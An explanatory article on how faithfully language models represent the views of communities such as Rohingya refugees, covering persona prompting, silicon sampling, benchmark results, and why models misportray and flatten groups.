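# How faithfully language models represent the views of the communities they speak for

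## What it means for a model to speak for a community

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies, researchers, governments and aid agencies increasingly use these models to state what a group thinks or needs, such as how Black voters see a policy, what patients with a particular illness want from a clinic, or whether refugees intend to go home. The represented community is the group whose views the output is presented as expressing, whether or not anyone asked its members. Faithfulness is how closely the output matches what members of the group say, including how much they disagree with one another.

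Outsiders spoke for groups long before language models existed. An adviser to a refugee-led organisation said, "People are always speaking for the Rohingya and about the Rohingya," according to the Burmese news outlet DVB (2026). The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, and more than a million of them live in camps around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. The camps are a useful place to begin because several organisations have asked the refugees there about their needs, each by a different method.

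### One question, five kinds of answer

Suppose an aid official asks a chatbot what people in a Rohingya refugee camp need most. Three real sources could help answer the question. *The Illusion of Choice* (2025), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), surveyed 427 Rohingya patients at four MSF facilities. UN Bangladesh's *Rohingya Perspectives on Pathways to Safe, Dignified and Peaceful Future* (2025) draws on interviews and group discussions with 125 people. REACH (2023), a humanitarian research initiative, asked households in Bangladesh to name their priority needs. Here are five answers the official might get. The wording of the retrieved answer and of the prediction is invented for illustration.

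| Kind of output | What the official reads | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Financial security is the most important thing for us." | One new arrival's reply to MSF |
| Answer from retrieved testimony | New arrivals have no shelter of their own, stay with relatives and find the rations too small. | Passages that software found in a store of testimony |
| Summary of members' statements | People's priorities are physical safety, education, basic amenities, a way to earn money, and return to Myanmar. | UN Bangladesh's analysis of its interviews |
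| Estimate from survey data | Food is the first priority for 75% of refugee households. | REACH's household survey |
| Prediction from the group's name | Families in the camp most need food, clean water, shelter and medical care. | Patterns in the model's training text |

A chatbot could deliver all five statements in the same even tone, though they point to different things (money, shelter, safety, food). The prediction sounds as complete as the others but isn't based on any member's answer.

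A quotation can be traced to a speaker. UN Bangladesh labels its quotations with codes for the type of interview, the speaker's sex and group, and the position in the transcript. The code for "We have been made a leaderless community" shows that the line comes from a discussion among women who are registered refugees, and anyone who has the transcript can check it without learning a name. The code does not show how many others would say the same or why the writer chose that line.

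The retrieved answer comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages in a store of documents and the model writes its answer from them. If the system displays the passages, the official can check each sentence against its source. The search may still have missed relevant passages, and the model may have added something that is in none of the retrieved ones. Testimony here means what members have said or written about their own lives and views, with a known source. Grounding means tying an output to specific testimony or data from members so that someone can check it.

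Checking a summary takes more work, because it means checking both the full set of statements and how someone chose to group them. UN Bangladesh sorted its transcripts by theme, then checked the trends with four further discussion groups, 16 people in all. Even careful people make mistakes when they summarize. MSF's page of key findings gives 37% as the share of respondents *unaware* of a coming UN conference on the Rohingya, while the body of the same briefing gives 37% as the share who knew about it. A reader can catch the discrepancy only because the fuller account appears a few pages later.

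A survey estimate can be traced to a questionnaire, a sample and a date, though not to any one person. The date matters here because REACH's figure comes from 2023. By April 2026 the aid organisation IRC (2026) was describing dramatic cuts in food assistance to the same population, so the ranking of needs may well have changed.

For the prediction, the official can recover only the prompt and the name of the model. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that simulated answers involve neither a sampling process nor a real response process. A survey's margin of error comes from drawing a sample, so a prediction has no such margin. The prediction may be nearly right or badly wrong, and "nothing in the design reveals it", according to SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026), the website of a competition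 on predicting UN survey answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

During training, a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Neither process involves asking people for their views or counting how many hold each one.

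How a model represents a community depends partly on who wrote its training text. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that literate, affluent and institutionally connected people produce and preserve more documents than others, and that marginalised groups may appear through outsiders' descriptions. A model given only the name of a refugee camp is likely to draw on aid appeals and news reports, because those are the texts that mention the camp.

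A user or developer can steer a model's output in three main ways. Prompting gives the model text to continue or respond to, such as a question, instructions or documents, and does not change the model's weights. Persona prompting is a type of prompting that instructs the model to answer as a person with stated characteristics, such as age, race or party. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as the posts of one online forum.

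Commercial chatbots have already gone through a good deal of post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining a model for specific tasks after its main training. Neuman worries that post-training may reward a restrained, institutional manner, so that one moderate answer hides several groups of people with incompatible values.

The remaining control, sampling temperature, governs how the software picks among the probable tokens. If the model gives option *i* the probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature *T* the software picks it with probability

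*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

Temperature (*T*) changes how varied a model's answers are without using any information about how varied people's views are. At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely answer, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Suppose a model had learned REACH's proportions exactly, with food the first need for 75% of refugee households, shelter for 9% and everything else together for 16%, and each answer were a single token. At *T* = 1 it would answer "food" 75% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 that would rise to about 94%, and close to zero the model would answer "food" every time, leaving out the quarter of households with other first needs even though it had learned their share. At *T* = 2 the figure would fall to about 55%, making the answers more varied than the households' actual needs.

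### Plausible, accurate, faithful, authorised

People who praise or criticise these outputs often mean different things by "good". Four properties are worth keeping apart.

An output is plausible if it sounds right. Language models are very good at producing plausible text because training rewards likely wording. Plausibility is also the only property that readers can judge from the text alone, and readers who have never met a member of the group judge it badly. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues write that "plausible is not the same as accurate" in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, an article for the UN refugee agency UNHCR.

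Accuracy, in the narrow sense used here, means matching a group's average or most common answer. Current models can fail even at this. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) prompted three leading models to answer as members of various social groups in the United States and Canada and compared the results with ten high-quality surveys. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the average of the whole survey would have been.

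A model can also match a community's average answer without describing any of its members. If half of a camp rates its safety at 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it at 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly, though no one in the camp gave that answer. A faithful model also has to reflect the spread of answers and what members mean by their own terms. Many of UN Bangladesh's participants used "justice" interchangeably with the restoration of rights and citizenship. In nearly 70% of the discussions, people said that this is what justice would mean, and in 58% they raised punishment of the perpetrators. An output reporting that the Rohingya want justice would be accurate but would still mislead a reader who takes the word to mean trials. Neuman similarly distinguishes between copying a group's vocabulary, approximating its survey averages, and reproducing its trade-offs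 and internal disagreements, and holds that only the last would justify treating a simulated person as a serious guide to how real people reason.

An output is authorised if members of the community agreed to be represented in this way. Comparing texts cannot establish whether they agreed. UN Bangladesh told participants the purpose and intended use of the research before they consented. Their consent covers a report, but it does not obviously extend to a chatbot that someone later builds on the transcripts.

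Members who agree to let a model speak for them could also be agreeing to different roles. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on an old distinction in political theory between a delegate, who conveys constituents' views, and a trustee, who follows their own judgement of what is best. A model that reports what refugees say they need is trying to act as a delegate, while one that works out what they "really" need is acting as a trustee, often without anyone having decided that it should.

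Technical definitions of representation can leave out permission. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker, 2025) defines digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that a decision procedure yields an equivalent outcome. A proxy could meet that definition without the person knowing about it. A spokesperson whom everyone elected, on the other hand, has permission to speak for the voters but can still misjudge what they think.

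### Which view, and whose community

A community may share a single "authentic view" on some questions but not on others, so a sentence beginning "the Rohingya believe" can be right about one question and wrong about another. All 109 people in UN Bangladesh's main round of consultations said that Rohingya could not live safely under the Arakan Army, the armed group that now controls most of their home region. They disagreed about what the Arakan Army could do to change their minds. Of the 109, 28 said that nothing would, and the other 81 named a range of changes, most often equal rights and citizenship. They also disagreed about who speaks for them. Nearly 45% saw no effective leadership, nearly 30% were mildly positive about existing representatives, and the rest, mainly women, were neutral or did not know of any.

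How much a community disagrees also depends on who is counted as part of it, and its members seldom decide that. In Cox's Bazar, access to formal aid depends on biometric registration with UNHCR, and new arrivals told MSF that they had waited months for it. A sample from the register would miss these people when they have the least. MSF sampled patients at its own facilities, which leaves out those who never reach one, and it does not claim to represent the Rohingya as a whole. UN Bangladesh excluded some camps because of security and travel restrictions, and excluded community figures with suspected links to armed groups. But it sought out Hindu Rohingya, disabled people and hijra (a South Asian third-gender community), whom a random sample of this size might easily have missed.

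Even the group's name can be in dispute. One of UN Bangladesh's interviewees said that the Arakan Army had stopped saying "Rohingya" and started saying "Muslims". Defining the community more broadly can also hide the group's views. An average for "people in Cox's Bazar", for example, would describe neither the refugees nor their Bangladeshi neighbours. IRC surveyed 500 households in the camps and the surrounding Bangladeshi communities and found that 2% of refugee parents felt hopeful about their children's futures, compared with 84% of their neighbours.

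Researchers who work with online data define membership differently. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce the reactions of 207 communities, each a subreddit (a discussion forum on Reddit). Membership then means posting there, which is easy to measure, but people who post about an illness may be patients, parents or casual visitors. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that caretakers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and pushed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma was ignored. A prompt that says only "autistic people" does not determine whether the model will repeat their views or those of the people who have spoken for them.

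### Where people use these outputs

In survey research, a synthetic respondent is a model-generated stand-in for a person who might answer a survey. Researchers use synthetic respondents to test questionnaires. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), some published studies also use them in place of human samples. A synthetic respondent can help researchers find a confusing question even if its opinions are wrong, but a published finding about a group must at least be accurate.

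Product testing works in much the same way, with simulated respondents called "synthetic users". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) observes that their answers inform product, policy and market decisions.

Humanitarian agencies have a stronger reason to consider using models in place of surveys, because surveys are slow and expensive and the people hardest to reach are often those in greatest need. UNHCR's *Multi Sectoral Needs Assessment 2025* (2026) covered more than 3,000 households across 12 Sudanese states to plan the following year's aid to refugees. A model might fill in answers to questions that people skipped, or show which questions an agency could drop. MacLennan and Haupt's article also warns that a confident but wrong stand-in "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number" and may send help to the wrong place. SimulacraBench attempts to measure that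 danger by scoring models on the unpublished answers of about 40,000 people in 14 countries.

Public consultation raises the question of permission most directly. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) distinguishes AI that supports a discussion among people, AI that takes part in one, and AI that replaces the people, and warns that even a supporting tool may misrepresent participants when it summarises their views. Replacement is now plausible. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses simulated focus groups for election campaigns, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) considers simulating an entire public deliberation, which would require the model to predict both what people think now and how their views would change once they heard one another. Neuman holds that a government with a duty to consult a community cannot meet it by asking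 a model.

AI characters used in education, such as Amina, who is presented as a refugee, can answer questions from people who may never meet a refugee. These people have little to compare the answers with, so they can easily mistake plausible answers for an accurate account of refugees' views.

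## Predicting a group's views from a description of its members

When an official asks a chatbot what "Rohingya refugees" need, the model has to assume who those refugees are. Persona prompting gives the model more information. A researcher describes one person at a time, asks the model to answer as that person, and then adds up the answers as a pollster would. The output looks like a survey, with a sample size and separate figures for groups such as men, women and young people, although no real people were surveyed. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, notes that this practice is sometimes called "silicon sampling".

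### From profiles to percentages

The researcher first needs a set of profiles that matches the population. These often come from a real survey in which participants reported their age, sex, education and perhaps political party. Each synthetic respondent copies one participant's description. The researcher can also draw profiles from census-style tables that count how many people have each combination of characteristics.

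Software then writes each profile into a template. This prompt is invented, but typical:

> You are a 52-year-old Black woman living in a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. You finished high school, and your household earns about $45,000 a year. You usually vote for Democrats and go to church most weeks. Answer as this person would. Do you favor or oppose a limit on how much landlords can raise the rent each year? Choose one: strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose.

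The next prompt might describe a 23-year-old white man in Ohio and ask exactly the same question.

Researchers can collect the answers in several ways. The simplest is to record one reply per profile, but the sampling temperature then affects how much the replies vary. Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities may record the probability of each answer, such as 0.6 for "strongly favor", instead of sampling one. They can also drop the role-play, describe a whole group in the prompt, and ask what percentage of the group's members would choose each option.

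The last step is weighting, which makes each profile count in proportion to the number of real people it stands for. If *yᵢ* is 1 when persona *i* favours the rent limit and 0 when it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the persona's weight, the estimated level of support is

Σᵢ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*

Suppose 30% of a city's adults are under 35, and the researcher simulates 500 people under 35 and 500 older people. If 80% of the younger personas and 50% of the older ones favour the limit, the raw figure is 65%, and weighting by age lowers it to 59%. Weighting corrects the mix of personas but not their answers, so if the younger personas are right but only 40% of the city's real older residents favour the limit, true support is 52%. Simulating 10,000 personas instead of 1,000 would make the 59% estimate more stable but no closer to 52%.

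### The case for simulation

In 2022, when critics mostly described a language model's bias as one overall slant, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, argued that a model contains many biases, each resembling the outlook of a different part of the population. The right description in the prompt would then call up the right outlook. They named this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They proposed four criteria for it:

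- **Social science Turing test:** people can't distinguish the generated answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** someone who reads an answer can infer key parts of the profile behind it.
- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the profile in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in comparable human data.

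Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, and asked instead for repeated support across many datasets and groups. The Turing test measures plausibility, which a model can achieve while being wrong about the group. Only pattern correspondence requires a comparison with how real members answered.

In one study, researchers gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the backgrounds of real survey participants and asked it for four words describing Democrats or Republicans. They hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some by GPT-3 and some by the original participants. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

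In a second study, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict how participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had voted. GPT-3 predicted 39.1% support for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. For Donald Trump, it predicted 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. Its predictions for individual participants matched their choice of candidate in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year.

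That is less impressive than it sounds, because the profiles included each person's party and political ideology. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, whose party nearly determines their vote. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it was 59% in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, the last barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists already expect these voters to be unusually hard to predict. That is a fair defence of GPT-3, but it also means the method worked best where a simple rule based on party would have worked too. The 94% to 97% agreement for Black participants should be interpreted with similar caution. A large majority of Black voters chose the Democrat in all three elections, so a model that gave every Black persona that answer would have scored well without distinguishing between individual Black voters.

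A third study gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and asked it to predict the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average difference of only 0.026 between the GPT-3 data and the human data. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can learn which views tend to go together, but the result depends on knowing far more about each person than a label such as "Black voter" provides.

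### Predicting experiments

Some of the strongest results for simulation come from a different task, predicting the results of survey experiments. These experiments show people different versions of a message, question or story and measure the difference between their average answers, called the treatment effect. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how such a sample would respond to each version, then calculated the predicted effects from the simulated answers. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters.

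Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the study, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, has since appeared in *Nature*. The later version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't simply be due to memorized results. But GPT-4's predicted effects were systematically too large. In a second set of 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

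A model's predictions can correlate highly with actual effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is three times the actual shift. A campaign could still use the model to pick the best message, but should not use it to decide whether that message is worth paying for.

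Predicting an effect can also be easier than predicting an opinion, because any error that shifts both sets of answers equally cancels out when they are compared. Suppose a model predicts 70% support for a policy without a message and 74% with it, while the real figures are 50% and 54%. The model gets the 4-point effect right but overstates support by 20 points. So success at forecasting experiments doesn't show that a silicon sample can report a community's views, especially when the experiments used samples of the whole country.

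### What its supporters propose to use it for

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the fullest argument for continuing to simulate people with language models despite the method's known faults. They list five: too little variety in the answers, systematic errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike results produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think all five can be addressed, and point out that most studies have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy.

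Anthis and colleagues point out that making a model less biased in the everyday sense can make it worse at simulating a group. Men ran about 90% of the Fortune 500 companies in 2024, so a model trained to imagine equal numbers of male and female chief executives would misrepresent chief executives. A model that imagines American pharmacists as mostly men would also be wrong, since women now make up 60% of them. Anthis and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether a given bias raises or lowers accuracy, rather than assume that removing it must help.

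They are also wary of the standard demographic prompt. Telling a model that it is a 40-year-old Hispanic man may steer it towards text about ethnicity as well as text by Hispanic men, and small differences in wording can change its answers a lot. They recommend giving the model richer context, such as an interview with the person, and suggest asking it to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing the person.

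For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. Argyle and colleagues had a similar use in mind, and their first study cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

Gallup, the polling company, also sees a role for simulated responses in testing questionnaires before a full study, and suggests that they might model the responses of people who are hard to reach. The second use is attractive for an aid agency but riskier, because the agency may have no real answers to compare with the simulated ones, whereas a questionnaire test is followed by a survey of real people.

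Some encouraging evidence comes from outside the United States. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025) generated 189,696 synthetic profiles and compared their answers with a Chilean survey based on a random sample. On questions about trust, more than nine in ten answers matched (accuracy above 0.90). But accuracy varied considerably between questions, and the match was closest for people aged 45 to 59, so the result on trust is weak evidence of accuracy on other questions or for younger Chileans.

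### How the method performs now

On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a large test of whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. Its researchers built synthetic respondents from profiles of personal variables and called them "digital twins", a term that other researchers use for simulations based on long interviews with one person. They compared results on overall opinion, topical questions, factual knowledge and expressed certainty, and the diversity of views, and examined the effect of changing the AI model.

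Smith (2026) concludes in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys "do a poor job of estimating the public mood". They were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Those two groups mostly vote for opposing parties, so a simple left or right bias in the model is unlikely to explain both results.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the team's chapter on overall accuracy, reports that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. If, for example, 65% of Black adults supported a policy and a silicon sample put the figure at 97%, the sample would identify the majority view correctly but leave out almost all of the third of the group who disagreed. A politician reading the result would have no reason to look for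 them.

Pew has a stake in the question because its work consists of interviewing people, but its conclusions fit with earlier research. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is using AI* that Pew surveys real people and does not create or model synthetic public opinion. Pew had already summarized studies, its own and others', and reported that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. It added that AI may get better at imitating people's answers.

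*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of human behaviour. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and includes opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and risky choices. For each question, a model has to predict what share of a described population chose each option. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model did no better than dividing people equally among the options.

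The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning it closed about 40% of the gap between an even split and the real answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.6 and 34.5. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and worse on choices between actions. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and ratings of jokes, even the leading models often did worse than an even split.

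Hu and colleagues then asked five of the stronger models about specific groups, using the questions from five large surveys that groups answered most differently. All five scored lower than they had for the general population on the same questions. The size of the drop depended on what defined the group.

| What defined the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
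| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues think these drops are probably the upper limit of the problem, because the questions were the ones that divided groups most. But each prompt named only one characteristic. The models weren't asked about combined groups, such as older Black women, because the surveys included too few people in them for a reliable comparison. Many of the communities that people want a model to speak for are combined groups like these.

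The models in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. Today's models would probably score higher, since larger models did better than smaller ones and, among eight models, the SimBench score correlated closely with the score on a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning. But letting a model reason longer before answering made almost no difference, and sometimes lowered the score slightly. Hu and colleagues also found that post-training improved predictions where people mostly agree and harmed them where opinion is most divided. So progress in mathematics or programming doesn't necessarily make a model better at describing a divided community.

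The 2026 midterm elections let researchers test a recent model on results that could not have been in its training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to predict 14 Senate races, with 1,000 personas per state drawn from a table that divided the population into 21 million cells. Five weeks before the vote, its forecasts of the margin between the two parties had a root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. The forecasts picked the winner in 9 races and the polls in 10. Both leaned too Republican, the personas by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. The sample of 14 races is small, and Verasight has a commercial interest in this outcome because it sells surveys of real people. Even a perfect forecast would have confirmed only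 the predicted vote totals, because election results don't show why a particular group voted as it did.

Verasight also compared its personas with a large poll of voters, subgroup by subgroup. The personas usually got the direction of a divide right but understated its size, and they were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3, a far less capable model, also had trouble with independents. A profile without a clear party loyalty lacks the most useful information for predicting a person's views.

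Another test by the same company shows that a fairly accurate overall figure can hide much larger errors for the groups within it. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the overall synthetic figure for approval of Donald Trump was about four points off. For Black and Hispanic respondents the average error was roughly 15 points, and for some small subgroups it reached 30. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a national figure, but that doesn't make the estimate for Hispanic voters more accurate.

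### Gaps that grow and gaps that shrink

Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups, while Verasight found that they understate them. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which varied whose profile a model received and how many details the profile contained, found, like Verasight, that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most strongly for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

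In the comparison with ten North American surveys, Ratto found that models exaggerated the gaps between groups on some topics and understated them on others. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about people's circumstances, they erased differences between groups in access to services and other lived experience, which is the opposite of what *Necessary for What?* found. Different models could also misrepresent the same group in different directions on the same question.

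These findings don't necessarily contradict one another, since the studies used different models, questions and profiles. Together they show that silicon samples can shrink or exaggerate the gaps between groups, depending on the topic and the model. This rules out a simple remedy, because widening every gap by a fixed amount could improve some estimates and make others worse.

A difference between groups in a model's output may not exist among real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes a test in which researchers change one item in a profile, such as a person's religion, and keep everything else the same. It reports that the models' answers changed with every demographic item they received, including some that had no such effect in the human data. A simulated difference between Catholics and Protestants on rent control might therefore reflect a real disagreement, or only the mention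 of religion in the prompt.

Switching to another model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues compared four models from two families against simpler statistical methods fitted to real answers, using one American survey and one international survey. Persona prompting failed in the same two ways with all four models on both surveys.

Models also tend to make more errors about the people who are already consulted least. Ratto found that they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This counts heavily against Gallup's hope of modelling hard-to-reach groups, at least with today's persona prompts. *Necessary for What?* proposes that a survey organisation first test the method on questions it has already asked real people, then decide which estimates to trust. A pollster with decades of American surveys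 can do that easily, but an aid agency working with newly arrived refugees may have no earlier answers from them to test against.

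## Why predicted voices differ from the group's own

The errors in a silicon sample start in the model's training text, and later training and the persona prompt add to them. Misportrayal is output that resembles what outsiders (the "out-group") say about a group more than what its members (the "in-group") say about themselves. Flattening is output that varies less than the members' real answers.

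### Writing about a group and writing by its members

Web pages rarely record their authors' race, age or disability. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant has little reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her review how blind people write. The words "blind people" appear in discussions of blindness, so a prompt that contains them steers the model towards those discussions, whether or not blind people wrote them.

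Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by collecting outsiders' imitations as well as members' own answers. They chose 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity they recruited 100 members, who spoke for themselves, and 100 non-members, who answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. The researchers then asked four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers per question.

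People and models answered three questions in their own words. One was what it is like to be, for example, a non-binary person in American society. The other two were about political views on topics where survey data showed that the identity mattered most, which for gender included immigration and gun regulation. Participants also did annotation tasks, judging whether messages were offensive or rewriting complaints in a positive tone.

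Wang and colleagues deleted words that revealed the identity, then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on shared wording, similarity of meaning, and ratings on a five-point scale. With four models, that gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

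| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political views (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| White person | 23 | 15 |

On the political questions, the models' answers also leaned towards outsiders' imitations of Generation Z (27 of 48) and of women (26 of 48). Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. That could explain the odd result for White people, who rarely comment on their own race. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". People with impaired vision have no obvious reason to base their views on immigration on what they can't see, though a sighted person imagining those views might well do so.

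The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal, because neither people's real identities nor the models' personas changed the answers much. Wang and colleagues accept that a model might reasonably replace people in some labelling work that would otherwise cost too much.

The six measures reuse the same answers, so the 27 results out of 48 are not independent. Members and outsiders often didn't differ significantly, so a model could be "closer to outsiders" by only a small margin. Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and estimated that 8 of the men imitating women had used one, but none of the women had. For non-binary people, the estimates were 6 outsiders and 2 members. Those answers would make the outsiders look a little more like the models than they really were.

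Names might work better than group labels if the labels call up outsiders' writing, because people's names appear beside what they write. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names, in prompts such as "You are Darnell Pierre". This usually moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had said, though not all the way, and Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for White men and women. A name doesn't reveal that someone is blind or non-binary, so names can't help with the two groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

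Other research on disability fits this account. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reviews research showing that models tend to portray disabled people as lacking independence, and that some present disability as a condition to fix. These attitudes are common in society, so a model could easily learn them from text that disabled people did not write.

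### From likely words to uniform answers

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than members did on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more varied answers, and one said that either "he" or "they" was fine.

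Some groups were flattened more than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 500 short texts for each of 104 prompts, such as one asking for a funny story about an Asian American woman. They measured how alike the texts about each group were. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans, compared with 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04. People also tend to see groups with less power as more uniform.

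Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text. That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that a question in the training text is followed by "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. The model's average penalty is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability it gives to "yes". The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, and a model that put "yes" at 95% would incur a penalty more than 80% higher. So the objective favours the real proportions over a unanimous answer. But these are proportions of *text*. If a few members post constantly and most never post, a perfectly trained model will reproduce the views of the few. And when nothing in a passage reveals which part of a community its author belongs to, the model learns a blend of them all.

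All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had been further trained to follow instructions. Comparing models before and after that training is a better way to find out at what stage variety is lost.

### What assistant training removes

A base model has learned only to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, a company usually fine-tunes it on example answers and then on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method for the second step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for answers like the ones raters preferred and penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

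When raters disagree, RLHF greatly over-represents the majority, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves. The simplest case has two answers that the base model considers equally likely. If a share *p* of raters prefers the first answer, then ideal training gives that answer a probability of

*p*^(1/*β*) / (*p*^(1/*β*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*β*))

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 0.1, a 60% majority among raters becomes a 98% probability. The raters need not even feel strongly. If they slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the trained model may use that word almost every time.

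This formula has the same form as the one for sampling temperature, with *β* in place of *T*, so in the two-answer case a temperature of 10 would restore the 60/40 split. That temperature would also scramble the grammar of a whole paragraph. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, it was writing nonsense by the time it reached 1.4. The measure of unusual wording reached the human level, but the measures of meaning and opinion still fell short. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also reports that temperature can't recover the variety that training has removed.

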